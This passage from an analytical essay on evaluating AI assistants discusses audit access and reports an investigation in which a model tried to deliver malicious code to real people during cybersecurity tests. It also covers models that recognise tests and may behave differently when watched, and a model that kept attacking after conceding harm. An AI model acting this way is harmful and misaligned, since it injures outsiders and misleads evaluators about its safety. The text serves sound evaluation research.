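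The two approaches could share an interface. Casper and colleagues discuss one that would let auditors run white-box analyses on a developer's servers without copying the model, though they say making it both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem. They also suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. A user's assessment program might one day use the remote interface and report the findings in her vocabulary. Neither they nor Srivastava proposes this, but he asks how richer interfaces would change the resources needed for evaluation, and the remote interface could be one of them.

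Developers may prefer to offer less access. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing, and call it unsubstantiated. A company with that view could accept Srivastava's minimal interface quite easily. This makes his proposal more likely to be adopted, but it also creates a risk that companies will offer the interface instead of a deeper audit.

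A later investigation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what outside-the-box access might add. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why an Anthropic model had tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. They could read the model's full written reasoning. They suspected that its training had favoured completing tasks, but their evidence was indirect because they lacked information about the training process.

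### Systems that recognise a test

The same investigation exposed a problem with using simulators to predict behaviour in real use. The team ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether they attacked people outside the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

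This looks like a large improvement, but the later models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models behaved better or just recognised the test more often. Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity challenges, and they do not claim it applies to other work, such as filing.

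A model's suspicions about a test can distort the result in either direction. If the file assistant concludes that the folders are fake, it may take risks it would avoid with real ones, and the test will exaggerate the danger. If it concludes that it is being judged, it may take unusual care, and the test will understate the danger. The user sees only the result and can't tell which way to correct it. Such suspicions can be common. In 89% of runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

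Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. The original incident shows why, since Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. By the same reasoning, if the assistant destroys a photograph in a trial, the owner of the files should take that as a serious warning, while a trial with no damage is weaker evidence that the assistant is safe.

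Interpretability can help here because it may detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internals. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's scoring linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can use the figures to correct a test result.

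Applying the problem of test recognition to Srivastava's methods is again an inference. His papers mostly concern planning systems, which have no motive to mislead an assessor. The café robot's planner has no concept of a test, so it won't handle cans more carefully during one. The danger grows if users apply the same methods to assistants built on the strongest current models, the assistants people are most likely to trust with ten years of files.

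AISI's findings also weaken Srivastava's early suggestion that evaluators could save time by asking a system in which situations it could do a job. The investigators replayed the incident after adding evidence to the model's working notes that the target was a real person. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. With 16, it still continued the attack in every run. The comparison is loose, because Srivastava proposed asking what a system can do, while the experiment tested what a model will do. Still, the user would be unwise to rely on the assistant's word that it won't delete anything. The group's later methods are better here because they make the system act and then check what has changed.

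A file assistant should be easier to test realistically than a robot. The user can run it on a copy of her real folders, in the same software, so it may find few signs that it is being tested. Shared folders are harder to test this way because no colleagues are editing the documents in a private copy. She could also compare the capability model with recordings of real use, much as Nayyar and colleagues look for changes after an update. This could reveal that the assistant behaves differently outside tests, but only after it had begun work on the original files, so she would still need a backup.
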